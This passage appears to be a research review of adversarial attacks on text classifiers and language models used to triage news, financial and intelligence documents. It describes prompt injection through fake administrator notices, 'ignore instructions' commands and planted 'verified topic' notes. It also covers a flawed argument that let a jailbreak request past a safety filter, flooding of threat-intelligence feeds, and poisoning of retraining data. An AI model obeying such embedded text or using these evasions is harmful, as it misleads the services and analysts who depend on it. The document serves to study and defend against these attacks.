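Character edits preserve meaning best. Human readers had a median accuracy of 87.5 percent on original news items and 85.7 percent on those altered by HotFlip. Readers gave the original label to 94.9 percent of the texts altered by TextBugger and 95.5 percent of unaltered texts. They also noticed 30 percent of the planted errors, compared with 38 percent of the mistakes already there. Those texts were film reviews and online comments, where mistakes are common, so a misspelling in a news agency's headline would probably attract more attention.

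Word substitution leaves no spelling errors for software to catch, but few words have a true synonym. Ebrahimi and colleagues found this when they adapted HotFlip to whole words. They required each replacement to have an embedding close to the original word's and the same part of speech, and they did not allow changes to stop-words. Under those rules, one or two replacements misled a film-review classifier in only 41 cases, 2 percent of the reviews it had classified correctly.

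A paraphrase rewrites the whole sentence and can keep the meaning while changing most of the words. Some researchers generate paraphrases with translation software, but the quality of the paraphrase limits the quality of the attack. Morris and colleagues considered BERT's performance on good paraphrases an open question.

An experiment with human attackers suggests that people mislead a classifier more often when they can write freely than when they must edit an existing text. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 paid volunteers to mislead a film-review classifier. The volunteers succeeded with 80 percent of their texts when they could write whatever they liked, but with only 49 percent when they had to edit an existing review one word at a time and preserve its meaning.

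Some attacks add text and leave every original word in place, as when "historic" was inserted into an entry about a stock exchange. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020), a survey, describes "universal triggers", phrases that push a sentiment classifier towards a chosen label. Researchers find these phrases using access to one model's internals, but the phrases can also work on other models. The same phrase works on many texts, so there is no need to search for a new one each time. But added text can change the meaning of the original. For example, a negative review with the word "Excellent" added becomes confusing and may no longer read as negative.

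### Whether the meaning survives

Jin and colleagues had two native speakers judge 100 film-review sentences that TextFooler had altered. The judges gave the altered and original sentences the same label in 92 percent of cases and rated their similarity at 0.91 out of 1 on average.

Morris and colleagues objected to asking people whether two passages are similar, because people may say yes when the passages share most of their words, even if the remaining few reverse the meaning. When they asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 on a scale of 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree". One of these edits, to a passage about a film, changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike".

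Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, set a harder test. They showed raters each replacement within a short stretch of text, and only 24 percent of TextFooler's replacements averaged above "somewhat agree" for preserving the meaning. An altered text counted as valid only if every replacement in it passed. If $q$ is the share of replacements that pass and $p(i)$ the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words, the share of valid attacks is about

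$$\sum_i p(i)\,q^i$$

With $q$ at 0.24, a text with one replacement has a 24 percent chance of being valid, a text with two about 6 percent, and a text with three just over 1 percent. The researchers concluded that between 96 and 99 percent of successful attacks by four programs did not preserve the meaning. The worst of the four, BAE, uses BERT to propose words that fit the gap, but a word that fits can still mean something else. In an example from Singh and colleagues, BAE replaces "tears" with "greed" in a list of a film's emotions.

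This formula treats replacements as independent, and one clumsy synonym disqualifies a whole text. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, used a less strict test, asking whether people would still give the text the same label. In a survey with 378 participants and nine attacks, participants gave 28 percent of the altered reviews a different label from the original's. But they also disagreed with the official label on 11 percent of unaltered reviews, so the edits account for only about 17 percentage points. Participants correctly labelled 86 percent of the texts altered by the TextFooler attack, which was not significantly worse than for originals, but only 55 percent of those altered by the BAE attack, little better than guessing.

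TextFooler therefore does badly in one study and well in another, and both results can be right. A review can lose several details and still be clearly hostile, but an analyst reading an intelligence report needs the details as well as the category. One of the programs that Singh and colleagues tested changed "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in a news item about a Senate vote. A topic classifier should give both versions the same label, but the day may be the most important word in the call about the bridging company.

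Participants in the 2023 survey also suspected that a computer was involved in 60 percent of altered reviews and 21 percent of unaltered ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that current attacks are impractical where people are involved. This conclusion is persuasive for false stories, which have to get past a filter and then convince readers. It is less reassuring for triage, where people read only what the classifier has passed on.

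Human attackers also often changed the meaning of the text. In the Mozes study, independent raters found that only 58 percent of the volunteers' successful edits kept the review's sentiment, compared with 93 percent of TextFooler's. Since the volunteers had a 49 percent success rate, about 28 percent of their attempts both fooled the classifier and kept the sentiment.

### Success under stricter rules

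Morris and colleagues next tightened TextFooler's limits on edits until raters agreed, on average, that the edits preserved the meaning, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate against BERT on three review datasets fell from 85–93 percent to 5–14 percent.

Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler owed part of its original success to comparing each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original, so a series of small permitted edits can add up to a large change. They corrected this and then raised the two similarity limits in stages. Both limits are cosine similarities, which equal 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and fall as their directions diverge.

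| Rules for TextFooler | Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Success on news items | Success on Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.50 | 0.88 | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Loophole closed | 0.50 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| Stricter | 0.70 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| Stricter | 0.70 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| Strictest | 0.80 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The low figures tend to be underestimates. Hauser and colleagues point out that very strict limits, including those Morris and colleagues chose, also exclude replacements that human raters accept. A failed search doesn't prove that no misleading edit exists, since a better search, or one that tries other kinds of edits, might find one. Even a rate of 10 percent would matter to an intelligence service if the affected reports were the ones an opponent most wanted to hide.

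### What the rate leaves out

An attack success rate should count only texts that the classifier got right before the edits. Suppose 20 relevant messages arrive in a day and the classifier flags 15. If a researcher counted every relevant message the classifier missed after an attack, an attacker who changed nothing would have a success rate of 5 out of 20, or 25 percent. Now suppose the attacker edits all 20 messages and hides six of the 15 that the classifier would have flagged, while the five it already missed stay hidden. The attack success rate is 6 out of 15, or 40 percent. The service should care about recall, which falls from 75 to 45 percent, because it also includes ordinary misses.

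The same care applies to claims that texts altered to mislead one model also mislead others. Jin and colleagues tested BERT on film reviews that TextFooler had altered to mislead two older networks. BERT correctly classified 90.2 percent of the reviews altered for one network and 87.9 percent of those altered for the other, only slightly below its 90.9 percent on unaltered reviews. Li and colleagues report that 54 percent of abusive comments altered to mislead their own simple model also misled a service called ParallelDots. But that service had mislabelled about 28 percent of the unaltered comments, so some of the 54 percent may be ordinary error.

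### How many tries an attacker gets

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker can submit a text, see its score and try again. Someone whose phone calls are intercepted by a foreign agency sees no score. An employee who words messages to evade a compliance filter might learn the outcome only when somebody asks about one. Someone who posts false news about a company can watch the share price, but it is a noisy signal of how any one fund's classifier labeled the post.

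People can mislead a classifier with fewer queries than programs need. The volunteers in the Mozes study needed an average of 11 queries for a successful edit that kept the sentiment, compared with 515 for TextFooler. However, the volunteers' count leaves out the queries used to find the words that influenced the classifier most, which were highlighted on their screens. An attacker with no access to the target can prepare edits on a similar model. In Li and colleagues' tests, film reviews prepared this way misled commercial services between 14.5 and 39.5 percent of the time.

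A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Dyrmishi and colleagues urge researchers to specify one and choose their measurements to fit it. Without one, engineers may spend time defending against garbled texts that no attacker would send. They may even make the classifier worse. When Morris and colleagues added TextFooler's altered reviews to BERT's training data, the model's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell.

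The argument for worst-case tests is that a service rarely knows what its opponent can do. Li and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. An opponent might obtain the public model that the service built its classifier from, and the service would not notice a successful evasion if nobody opened the misclassified text. Singh and colleagues argue that in fields such as finance, testers may prefer the strongest attack even if its edits are unrealistic, and that the number of queries matters little when the tester owns the model.

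It is easier to defend assuming that an attacker has full access to the classifier than being lenient about whether an edit preserves meaning. A tester can give the search program the model's gradients and unlimited queries, then count only the edited reports that analysts still read the same way. HotFlip's test of character edits came close to this. The program had full access to the classifier, and at least three people labelled each of the 300 altered news items in the human check.

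## Whether large language models read altered text more reliably

Most published attacks on text classifiers target BERT, a 2018 model with roughly 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Large language models have billions of parameters and are trained on far more text. They handle misspellings better than small classifiers do, but there is weaker evidence that they handle synonyms better. A writer can still change a large model's answer by adding an argument or an instruction to the text.

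### Typing errors

Language models of the same size can differ widely in how well they handle typing errors. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 downloadable models at sorting users' requests to a digital assistant. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate on clean requests, at 71.8 percent, but with typing errors it lost nearly nine times as many percentage points as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost only 1.3. The test used a single random set of errors, so the exact ratio means little. Still, a service that chose its classifier by accuracy on clean text could easily pick the less robust model.

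The effect of typos also depends on the task. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that Qwen models judged whether one sentence follows from another almost as well when 10 percent of the text contained errors as when none did. On mathematics problems, which need several steps of reasoning, their accuracy fell from about 40 to 27 percent at the highest error level. Larger models scored better overall but also lost accuracy.

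### Model size and computation

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether larger classifiers better withstand deliberate attacks. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters on six tasks: recognising spam, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, choosing the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, choosing the more harmless of two, checking whether two passwords match and comparing the lengths of two words. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the first four tasks.

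The attacks left the original text unchanged and appended meaningless tokens. One attacked email, an automatic notice about a failed download, ended with a string of unrelated words that included "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched". The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), added ten tokens and used the model's gradients to improve them over ten rounds for spam, film reviews and passwords, and over two rounds for the other tasks. For comparison, a cruder attack drew ten random tokens up to 1,280 times, and a third, BEAST, added 25 tokens one at a time. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

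On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to mislead than one with 124 million, and size made no difference on the word-length task. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size seemed to help with film reviews and harmlessness but not with spam. Even the smallest models classified at least 98 percent of unaltered email correctly, so a test on unaltered email would not have shown these differences.

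Howe and colleagues then applied adversarial training, which adds attacked texts with their correct labels to the training data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90 percent to under 20. To compare the two sides, they asked how much computation $A$ an attacker needs for a 2 percent success rate after the defender has spent $D$ on adversarial training. Within the range they tested, the relationship is roughly

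$$A \propto D^{k}, \qquad k < 1$$

If $k$ were 0.5, a defender who quadrupled the training compute would only double the compute an attacker needs, so the attacker gains when both sides double their compute. This holds for every model size in the study, but larger models start from a better position, and Howe and colleagues suggest, by extrapolation, that very large ones might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

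The formula compares rates of growth, not total computation. The defender trains once, while the attacker must spend computation on every text and, with GCG, needs the model's gradients. However, the attacker can change method, and training against tokens at the end of a text gave no model reliable protection against tokens at the beginning. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) have since cut the computation for each step of a related training method by 29.6 percent on average, with a moderate loss of robustness. A fixed saving like this lowers the defender's total computation without changing $k$.

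### Edits and rewrites

Howe and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers, but many users ask a general model for a label instead. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B this way on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false political statements. They first tried PromptAttack, an older method in which a language model inserts characters, adds typing errors, swaps synonyms or paraphrases. PromptAttack changed at most 1.15 percent of correct answers. That is far below TextFooler's published rates against BERT, but PromptAttack, unlike TextFooler, works without the classifier's scores.

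Guided rewriting was far more effective. In the researchers' own method, one language model suggests a reason for the text's label, a second plans how to counter that reason, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth scores its similarity to the original. The attacker sees only the label and has up to eight further rounds. Against GPT-4o, the method succeeded on 47 to 97 percent of texts, depending on the dataset, and cost an average of seven cents per text.

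Those rates depend on a language model's judgement of similarity. As the judge, Llama-3-70B gave high similarity scores to many spam messages rewritten by a simpler version of the attack, even though they kept only fragments of the originals. Human raters rejected many of TextFooler's supposedly equivalent edits and might reject many of these rewrites too.

### Arguments that leave the facts alone

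In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked more carefully whether their edits left the correct answer unchanged. They attacked jev-1.13.0, a TypeSafe model that online services use for tasks such as screening messages. It is a decision model, a language model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. They assembled 862 questions from areas such as customer support and content moderation. In most attacks, another language model proposed edits, and the attack used Jev's answers to choose among them.

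Language models then reviewed the edits and discarded those that had changed the correct answer, which left 5,586 of 7,802. Hu and colleagues attacked only questions that Jev had answered correctly. They sent Jev each altered version three times and counted the attack as successful if at least two answers were wrong. Jev answered unaltered questions incorrectly only 0.17 percent of the time.

| Change | Correct decisions reversed |
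|---|---|
| Answer options in a new order | 2.4% |
| One passage paraphrased | 8.0% |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 9.1% |
| Characters changed inside words | 24.1% |
| Someone's opinion about the answer added | 57.5% |
| Irrelevant background added | 67.4% |
| Flawed argument for a wrong answer added | 77.2% |
| Notice from a fake administrator added | 86.1% |
| Command to ignore the question's instructions added | 92.0% |

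Character edits look much less dangerous than they did in 2018, when TextBugger misled commercial services on most film reviews. Against Jev, a successful character attack took a median of 578 queries. Synonym attacks succeeded against Jev 9.1 percent of the time, which is within the 5 to 14 percent that TextFooler achieved against BERT under Morris and colleagues' stricter rules for counting successes. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but stricter counting may explain much of the apparent progress against synonym attacks.

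The flawed argument is more worrying because it changes no facts and contains no command. In one case, a customer asked how many disposable virtual cards they could create per day, and Jev correctly chose "limit". After the researchers appended an argument that the direct answer must be the account balance, Jev chose "balance" with a confidence of at least 0.96. A financial text could mislead a classifier in the same way even if its writer had no intent to deceive software. If Norvale Foods recalls its infant formula, the company may well argue in its press release that the recall proves its quality control is strict, and a classifier misled by that argument would score the recall as good news.

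The 77.2 percent figure would be easier to interpret alongside a human score on the same texts, because people fall for bad arguments too. Another weakness is that 586 of the 862 reference answers were Jev's own stable answers, although a panel of three language-model agents agreed with nearly all of them.

Arguments that mislead one model also tend to mislead others, whereas TextFooler's synonyms mostly did not. Hu and colleagues tested the altered texts on eight open decision models without searching for new edits. Changes to wording reversed at most about 12 percent of any model's correct decisions, but added opinions, background and arguments together reversed 54 to 91 percent. An attacker who never sees the target model's scores, such as someone whose calls a foreign agency intercepts, could therefore prepare an argument using another model.

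The researchers also tested a working filter, Agentgateway, which uses Jev to block requests that try to make a chatbot drop its rules. The filter rejects any request that scores 2 or more on a scale from 0 to 3. A known malicious request scored 2.5. With an added argument that it was only asking for a certain answer format, the same request scored about 1.8 and passed in all three trials.

### Misleading cues and disguised questions

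Larger models are better at ignoring some misleading cues. For example, "If the company moves, the river crossing will fail" contains the words "the company moves" but does not report that the company is moving. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested seven decision models on sentence pairs with this kind of misleading cue. The two models with fewer than one billion parameters answered only 16 to 21 percent of the misleading cases correctly, while every model with at least three billion avoided this failure.

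Large models still misread text that is more heavily disguised. Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026), in *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, had GPT-4o rewrite 500 mathematics problems to look like programming tasks while preserving every mathematical fact. The easy version adds a few programming terms, the medium one begins with a line of code, and the hard one presents the problem as a software bug report. The classifier only had to recognise each problem as mathematics, not solve it.

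| Classifier | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 98% | 64% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 93% | 64% | 34% |
| Small trained classifier using Qwen3-32B's embeddings | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0% |
| RoBERTa, a fine-tuned model similar to BERT | 10.6% | 5.6% | 0% |

The gap between GPT-5 and RoBERTa exaggerates the effect of the disguise, because RoBERTa had learned from easier school exercises and recognised only 42 percent of the undisguised problems. The third row is more informative, because the same small classifier recognised 87 percent of the undisguised problems. A few programming terms were enough to make it fail, even though its embeddings came from a model with 32 billion parameters. When Chen and colleagues compared simple statistics of that model's internal numbers with averages for each category, without training a classifier, accuracy was 92 percent on the easy version, 81 percent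 on the medium one and zero on the hard one. A large model's embeddings therefore don't protect a service if the classifier on top has learned superficial cues from a narrow set of examples.

Chen and colleagues describe the collection as a controlled stress test, and they ran GPT-5 and GPT-5-Nano only to confirm that the levels became harder. The correct labels in the hard version are debatable, since a reasonable person might classify a bug report as programming even if it contains mathematics. Part of GPT-5's fall to 64 percent may therefore reflect disagreement about the category. Intelligence analysts face a similar ambiguity when a weapons delivery is written as a farm-supply invoice, but their service knows which reading it needs.

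### Orders inside a document

A large language model receives the classification request and the document as one sequence of tokens. It is trained to follow instructions, and must infer from context which words are instructions and which are material to classify. If the document contains a sentence that resembles an order, or an official note about how to label it, the model may act on that sentence. Researchers call this prompt injection. A fine-tuned BERT classifier has no comparable weakness, because it takes no instructions. Added words can still shift its score, but only in the way "historic" did for the stock exchange.

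Some developers have made their models less vulnerable to injection attacks by training them to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's text. Sultana and colleagues credit this training for GPT-4o's resistance to an older injection attack, which succeeded on at most 6 percent of texts with GPT-4o and 38 to 100 percent with Llama-3-70B.

Newer models still fail on subtler wording. In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added to news articles a short note asserting that a wrong topic was the verified one. In the first test, the note made gpt-6-luna return that topic for 60 percent of articles, Kimi-K3 for 26 percent and Qwen3.8-Flash for 23 percent. When the note also described the topic as certain, all three models returned it for at least 99 percent. An attacker could write either note without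 access to the models.

Two dedicated decision models were harder to mislead. The first note misled Microsoft-Decision-1 on about 1 percent of articles and Jev 1.14 on 7 to 10 percent. The second misled them on about 75 percent and 11 to 16 percent, respectively. But notes that the researchers found by searching for each model's weaknesses misled them on 95 and 78 percent.

A brief warning not to obey the article did little to protect the three general models from the second note. The note's success rate fell to between 1 and 3 percent when Yao and colleagues marked where the article began and ended and stated in a separate developer message that everything between the marks was data. When they put the same rules after the question instead, the note still worked on 33 percent of articles for gpt-6-luna.

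### Confidence as a warning sign

One safeguard is to have a person review uncertain answers. Yao and colleagues found that answers changed by a planted note tend to have lower confidence than normal ones. If one changed answer and one normal answer are picked at random, the changed answer has the lower confidence about 92 percent of the time.

A service can tolerate few false alarms. Most normal answers have a top probability close to 1, so an alarm that goes off for only 5 percent of them needs a low threshold. In the first test, it went off only when the top probability fell below roughly 0.62 to 0.72. It missed a sports article that gpt-6-luna mislabelled as world news with a probability of 0.73. The first note changed the label of 114 of the 189 articles whose normal label differed from the attacker's. The alarm missed 76 of these 114 successful attacks, or 67 percent.

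The alarm missed 36 to 73 percent of altered articles across the three general models and two news tests, though this result depends heavily on which normal articles the researchers used to set it. It missed 95 to 100 percent of articles with the note that claimed certainty, because the claim raised the model's confidence in the wrong label. A trading agent could act on such a label before anyone checked it.

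Arguments also defeat the safeguard. Hu and colleagues simulated a service that acts on Jev's answers when their confidence is at least 0.8 and refers the rest to staff. Across all their attacks, 41.3 percent of the answers that the service would normally have acted on went to staff instead, and 13.8 percent led to a wrong automatic action. The extra referrals would themselves harm an intelligence service, since an opponent could flood analysts with cases that the software used to handle.

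A field labelled "confidence" may also contain less information than its name suggests. Delaunay found that Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, calculates it from the highest probability $p_{\max}$ and the number of options $K$:

$$c = \frac{p_{\max} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

With four topics and a top probability of 0.73, the confidence is 0.64. Both numbers rank answers to the same question in the same order, so checking the confidence adds nothing to checking the top probability.

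### Which weaknesses have changed

Large language models are clearly less vulnerable to misspellings than earlier models were. A few typing errors seldom change their answers, and attackers who search for damaging errors now need many queries to achieve a modest success rate. Reliance on superficial cues has declined less, and it returns when developers train a small classifier on a large model's embeddings. Adding meaningless tokens still works against classifiers of any size that have had no adversarial training.

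The vulnerability to arguments may predate instruction-following models. In Hu and colleagues' study, flawed arguments reversed 63 and 55 percent of the correct decisions made by two models that compare embeddings and do not follow instructions. Earlier attacks on BERT mostly edited words, so they would not have revealed this weakness. The tendency to obey orders in a document, by contrast, began with instruction-following models.

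A model's answer to one question can change when the same request includes another. A triage system, for example, might ask in a single request whether a report is military and whether it is urgent. When Delaunay combined two questions in one request, the decision model Nimble-9B changed 15.2 percent of its answers to one of them, although the text was the same. Models that write out their reasoning can also reach their length limit before giving an answer. If a filter lets through any text it fails to judge, the attack would then succeed.

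The researchers tested the newest systems in these experiments (gpt-6-luna, Kimi-K3, Qwen3.8-Flash, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Jev 1.14) only on planted notes, using news articles and film reviews. The evidence on flawed arguments comes from jev-1.13.0 and a group of open decision models, and the evidence on disguised questions comes from GPT-5 and older or smaller models. None of the studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

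## Errors in the triage of intelligence documents

Researchers have tested text classifiers mostly on film reviews, news items and customer questions. They rarely test them on real government documents because the most important ones are secret. When they do, they use files that a government has released, and they usually train the classifier to predict how secret each file was because the files already carry that label. An analyst looking for signs of an attack has to make a different judgement, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about triage.

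### Predicting how secret a document is

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016) describes an early project that trained software on nearly a million US diplomatic cables, the messages that embassies exchange with the State Department. The cables dated from the 1970s, and officials had marked them secret, confidential, limited official use or unclassified. The software combined the votes of seven older algorithms, none of them a neural network. It used word counts and details such as the sender, recipient and subject, and it found 90 percent of the classified cables with fewer than 11 percent false positives.

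Using only the sender and recipient, a classifier found 95 percent of the cables marked above unclassified, but a third of the cables it flagged were false alarms. Rewording a message does not change its sender or recipient, so a classifier that uses these details as well as the text should be harder to mislead by rewording. Souza and colleagues did not test rewording or any other deliberate attack.

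Officials' labels were unreliable. Among the unclassified cables that the software rated most likely to be classified, hundreds were mislabelled in the database. One was a report on Japanese sensitivity about American inspection of nuclear facilities, and its text showed that it had originally been confidential. A classifier trained on such labels learns the mistakes, and a test that uses the same labels then counts some of its correct answers as errors. The most sensitive cables were also the most likely to be missing their electronic text, which had disappeared for 22 percent of secret cables, compared with 6.5 percent of cables at the two lowest classification levels.

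Pizzimenti and colleagues deliberately altered military documents. They worked with 21,643 declassified NATO documents and a BERT classifier that assigned each document to one of five sensitivity levels. One level is for unclassified documents. The other four are NATO's levels of secrecy, which Fortune's *NATO investigates online sale of classified military data* (2022) lists as Restricted, Confidential, Secret and Cosmic Top Secret, the highest.

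The researchers replaced words with synonyms, replaced them with antonyms, or changed characters inside them. They applied each kind of change to 10 or 40 percent of the words, chosen either at random or by ranking their influence on the classifier. Random selection resembles careless typing or a poor scan, whereas ranked selection resembles a deliberate attack and did far more damage in Jin and colleagues' tests on BERT.

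With ranked character changes to 10 percent of the words, the NATO classifier mislabeled every RESTRICTED and UNCLASSIFIED document. Random guessing among the five levels would get about one in five right. This result does not show that an attacker could steer a document to a chosen label. A classifier that labeled every document with garbled words SECRET would also score zero on these two levels, while labeling all the SECRET documents correctly.

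The harm from an error also depends on its direction. UNCLASSIFIED is the lowest level, so any error on an UNCLASSIFIED document labels it as more secret than it is, and people who need it can't get it. A RESTRICTED document can be misclassified in either direction, but only an UNCLASSIFIED label would expose it to the public.

Sensitivity is different from urgency, so the zero does not measure the share of threats that an intelligence service would miss. A report that an opponent has moved fuel to the border might be urgent but only RESTRICTED, while a COSMIC TOP SECRET paper on long-term budgets can wait until next week. A classifier could fail at judging one and do well at judging the other, depending on which words it relies on.

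Any reader would notice a change to 10 percent of the words, which means 30 misspellings on a 300-word page. But nobody reads a text that the classifier rejects, so this matters mainly if a simple spelling check runs first.

The antonym results are the hardest to interpret. Replacing "advance" with "retreat" probably leaves a document as secret as before, so a changed sensitivity label is still an error. In threat triage, the same edit would change the right answer, so a classifier that lowered its threat score might be correct.

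The test set held only 17 documents at the rarest level, COSMIC TOP SECRET, which is too few for firm conclusions. A single document changes the accuracy for that level by almost six percentage points. Even if the classifier had labelled all 17 correctly, its true error rate on such documents could still be as high as 16 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Pizzimenti and colleagues, who also tried retraining the classifier as a defence, could not have fixed this shortage by choosing a different method, because governments produce few documents at the highest level and release even fewer.

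Some attacks can alter an image of a document so that a text classifier receives the opposite of a word while a human reader still sees the original. In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) changed a few pixels in images of printed text so that Tesseract, a widely used character recognition program, read chosen words as their antonyms. For most of the 16 fonts they tried, this worked on over 90 percent of 120 word pairs. In an email about American forces in Afghanistan, the program read "increase" as "decrease". In a second test, which used news messages on four topics, the classifier assigned about 86 percent of the altered images they tested to the wrong topic they had chosen.

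An analyst who opened such an image would see nothing wrong, but the machine-readable copy used for searching and sorting would have the opposite meaning. However, Song and Shmatikov needed complete access to the recognition program and the classifier. The changes also rarely survive printing and rescanning, though Song and Shmatikov managed this for one word. The attack is therefore a greater threat to files that arrive as digital images than to captured paper.

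### An invented example of a missed report

No public experiment follows a single altered report through a working intelligence queue, so the following example is invented, including the place name and numbers. An intelligence service uses a classifier to score field reports for signs of a military build-up, with a decision threshold of 0.70. An observer writes: "Two fuel tankers and a field hospital arrived at the Varnholt rail yard after dark."

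Suppose, for simplicity, that the raw score is a sum. The phrase "field hospital" adds 1.4, "fuel tankers" adds 0.9, "rail yard" adds 0.5, and a constant subtracts 1.2, for a total of 1.6. The squeezing function turns this into a score of 0.83. The table shows the effect of three changes, each made separately.

| Change to the report | Raw score | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 0.83 | Passed on |
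| "Mobile clinic" for "field hospital" | 1.0 | 0.73 | Passed on, lower in the queue |
| "Feild hospitl" for "field hospital" | 0.5 | 0.62 | Rejected |
| "Left" for "arrived" | 1.5 | 0.82 | Passed on, with the meaning reversed |

The misspelt report drops below the threshold because the broken phrase now adds only 0.3 to the score. Any analyst would have understood the report. A hospital near a border is worth noticing because armies tend to move medical units forward when they expect casualties. The observer could have made both errors by accident while typing on a phone.

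The synonym may do harm even though it looks harmless in the table. If analysts only have time on a busy day for reports that score above 0.80, they will not open the one about the mobile clinic. The effective threshold is then 0.80, and it rises as the queue grows. An opponent could therefore keep analysts from reading the report without changing it, by adding other texts that score higher.

### Hiding a report and flooding the analysts

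Cybersecurity teams already use classifiers that are vulnerable to this second kind of attack. In a practice called cyber threat intelligence, they collect public posts and articles about new software flaws and break-ins, then use a classifier to select which ones the team will see. *False Alarms, Real Damage* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2025) tests how easily fabricated texts get past these classifiers.

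The researchers started with 11,074 real security posts from Twitter. For each one, GPT-4o wrote a text that kept the post's three most influential words and the look of a warning but was supposed to be unrelated to security. In one of their illustrations, a genuine notice reports a "remote code execution" (RCE) flaw, which lets an intruder run programs on someone else's computer. The false version keeps the abbreviation, the product name and an official-looking number but announces a "Remote Configuration Expansion" module.

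After three analysts discarded 1,340 texts that did not look like security posts, a specialised neural classifier trained on Twitter posts flagged 97 percent of the remainder as security-related. GPT-4o flagged 75 percent, although it had written such texts, and GPT-5-mini flagged 68 percent. On fakes based on passages from professional threat reports, the rates were 97, 81 and 74 percent, respectively.

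These false-positive rates measure how often texts designed to cause false positives succeeded, not how often the classifiers wrongly flag ordinary posts. They also depend on how far the researchers refined their instructions to GPT-4o and on which texts they discarded. Before the refinement, the specialised classifier flagged 87 percent of the texts and the two general models flagged 51 percent each. Counting the discarded texts as failed attacks lowers the specialised classifier's rate from 97 to 85 percent.

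More fundamentally, some of the labels may be wrong, because the analysts checked whether each text resembled a security post, not whether it was free of security content. If GPT-4o left any in, the classifier was right to flag the text. Shafee and colleagues also count false warnings about real products as fake texts, but these warnings are still about cybersecurity, and a classifier that sorts by topic can't be expected to detect that they are untrue.

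Another of their results is hard to explain. They mixed the 11,074 real posts with 5,000 ordinary posts and 5,000 fakes, and the specialised classifier scored a randomly chosen real post above a randomly chosen ordinary or fake one only 52.3 percent of the time. If it still ranked every real post above every ordinary one, it must have ranked real posts above fakes in only about 5 percent of comparisons. Either the fakes looked more like security posts than the real ones did, or the classifier also handled the ordinary posts badly in this test.

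Suppose a team can read 200 items a day, and its classifier normally passes on 150, of which 30 matter. The team can read them all. If an opponent hides one report, the team still finds the other 29, and the day looks normal. If an opponent instead posts 1,000 fakes and 97 percent get through, the queue grows to 1,120 items. Reading in no particular order, the team reaches about five of the 30 that matter. If 75 percent get through, as with GPT-4o, the queue has 900 items and the team reaches about seven, a gain of one or two reports. The flood doesn't change either classifier's recall, because each still flags every item it would have flagged otherwise.

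The two attacks also require different things of the attacker. To hide a report, the attacker must control its wording, while flooding requires only the ability to publish somewhere that the service collects from, and cheap language models can supply the text. However, analysts will notice a queue seven times its usual length, and they can use the fakes as training examples for the next version of the classifier, which they can't do with a report that stayed hidden.

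Flooding can work even if the classifier makes no mistakes. Shafee and colleagues had an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, write ten paraphrases of each real post, 110,740 in all. The specialised classifier correctly flagged 88 percent of them, since they described real threats. A fact-checker would not remove them, though software that groups near-identical reports might. The classifier missed the other 12 percent, which were also reworded versions of genuine warnings. It would probably have missed some of the originals too, so paraphrasing doesn't explain all of these errors.

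False alarms can later cause a classifier to miss real items. Many services retrain their classifiers on alerts that analysts have confirmed, so a fake that deceives an analyst becomes a training example with the wrong label. Shafee and colleagues simulated this over seven rounds of retraining. Recall was 93 percent after the first 500 fakes, 90 percent after 4,500, and 49 percent after all 9,402. The slow initial decline is dangerous because an engineer checking the early rounds would see little change. However, the simulation assumed that analysts had confirmed every fake. The real analysts knew the texts were fake and judged only their style, so their judgments do not show that a working team would accept thousands of them.

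### Whether an adversary could do this in practice

The best-known sceptical assessment comes from RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Defense Department than academic research implies. They imagined an American force searching for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted communications, and asked how the enemy could realistically keep it hidden.

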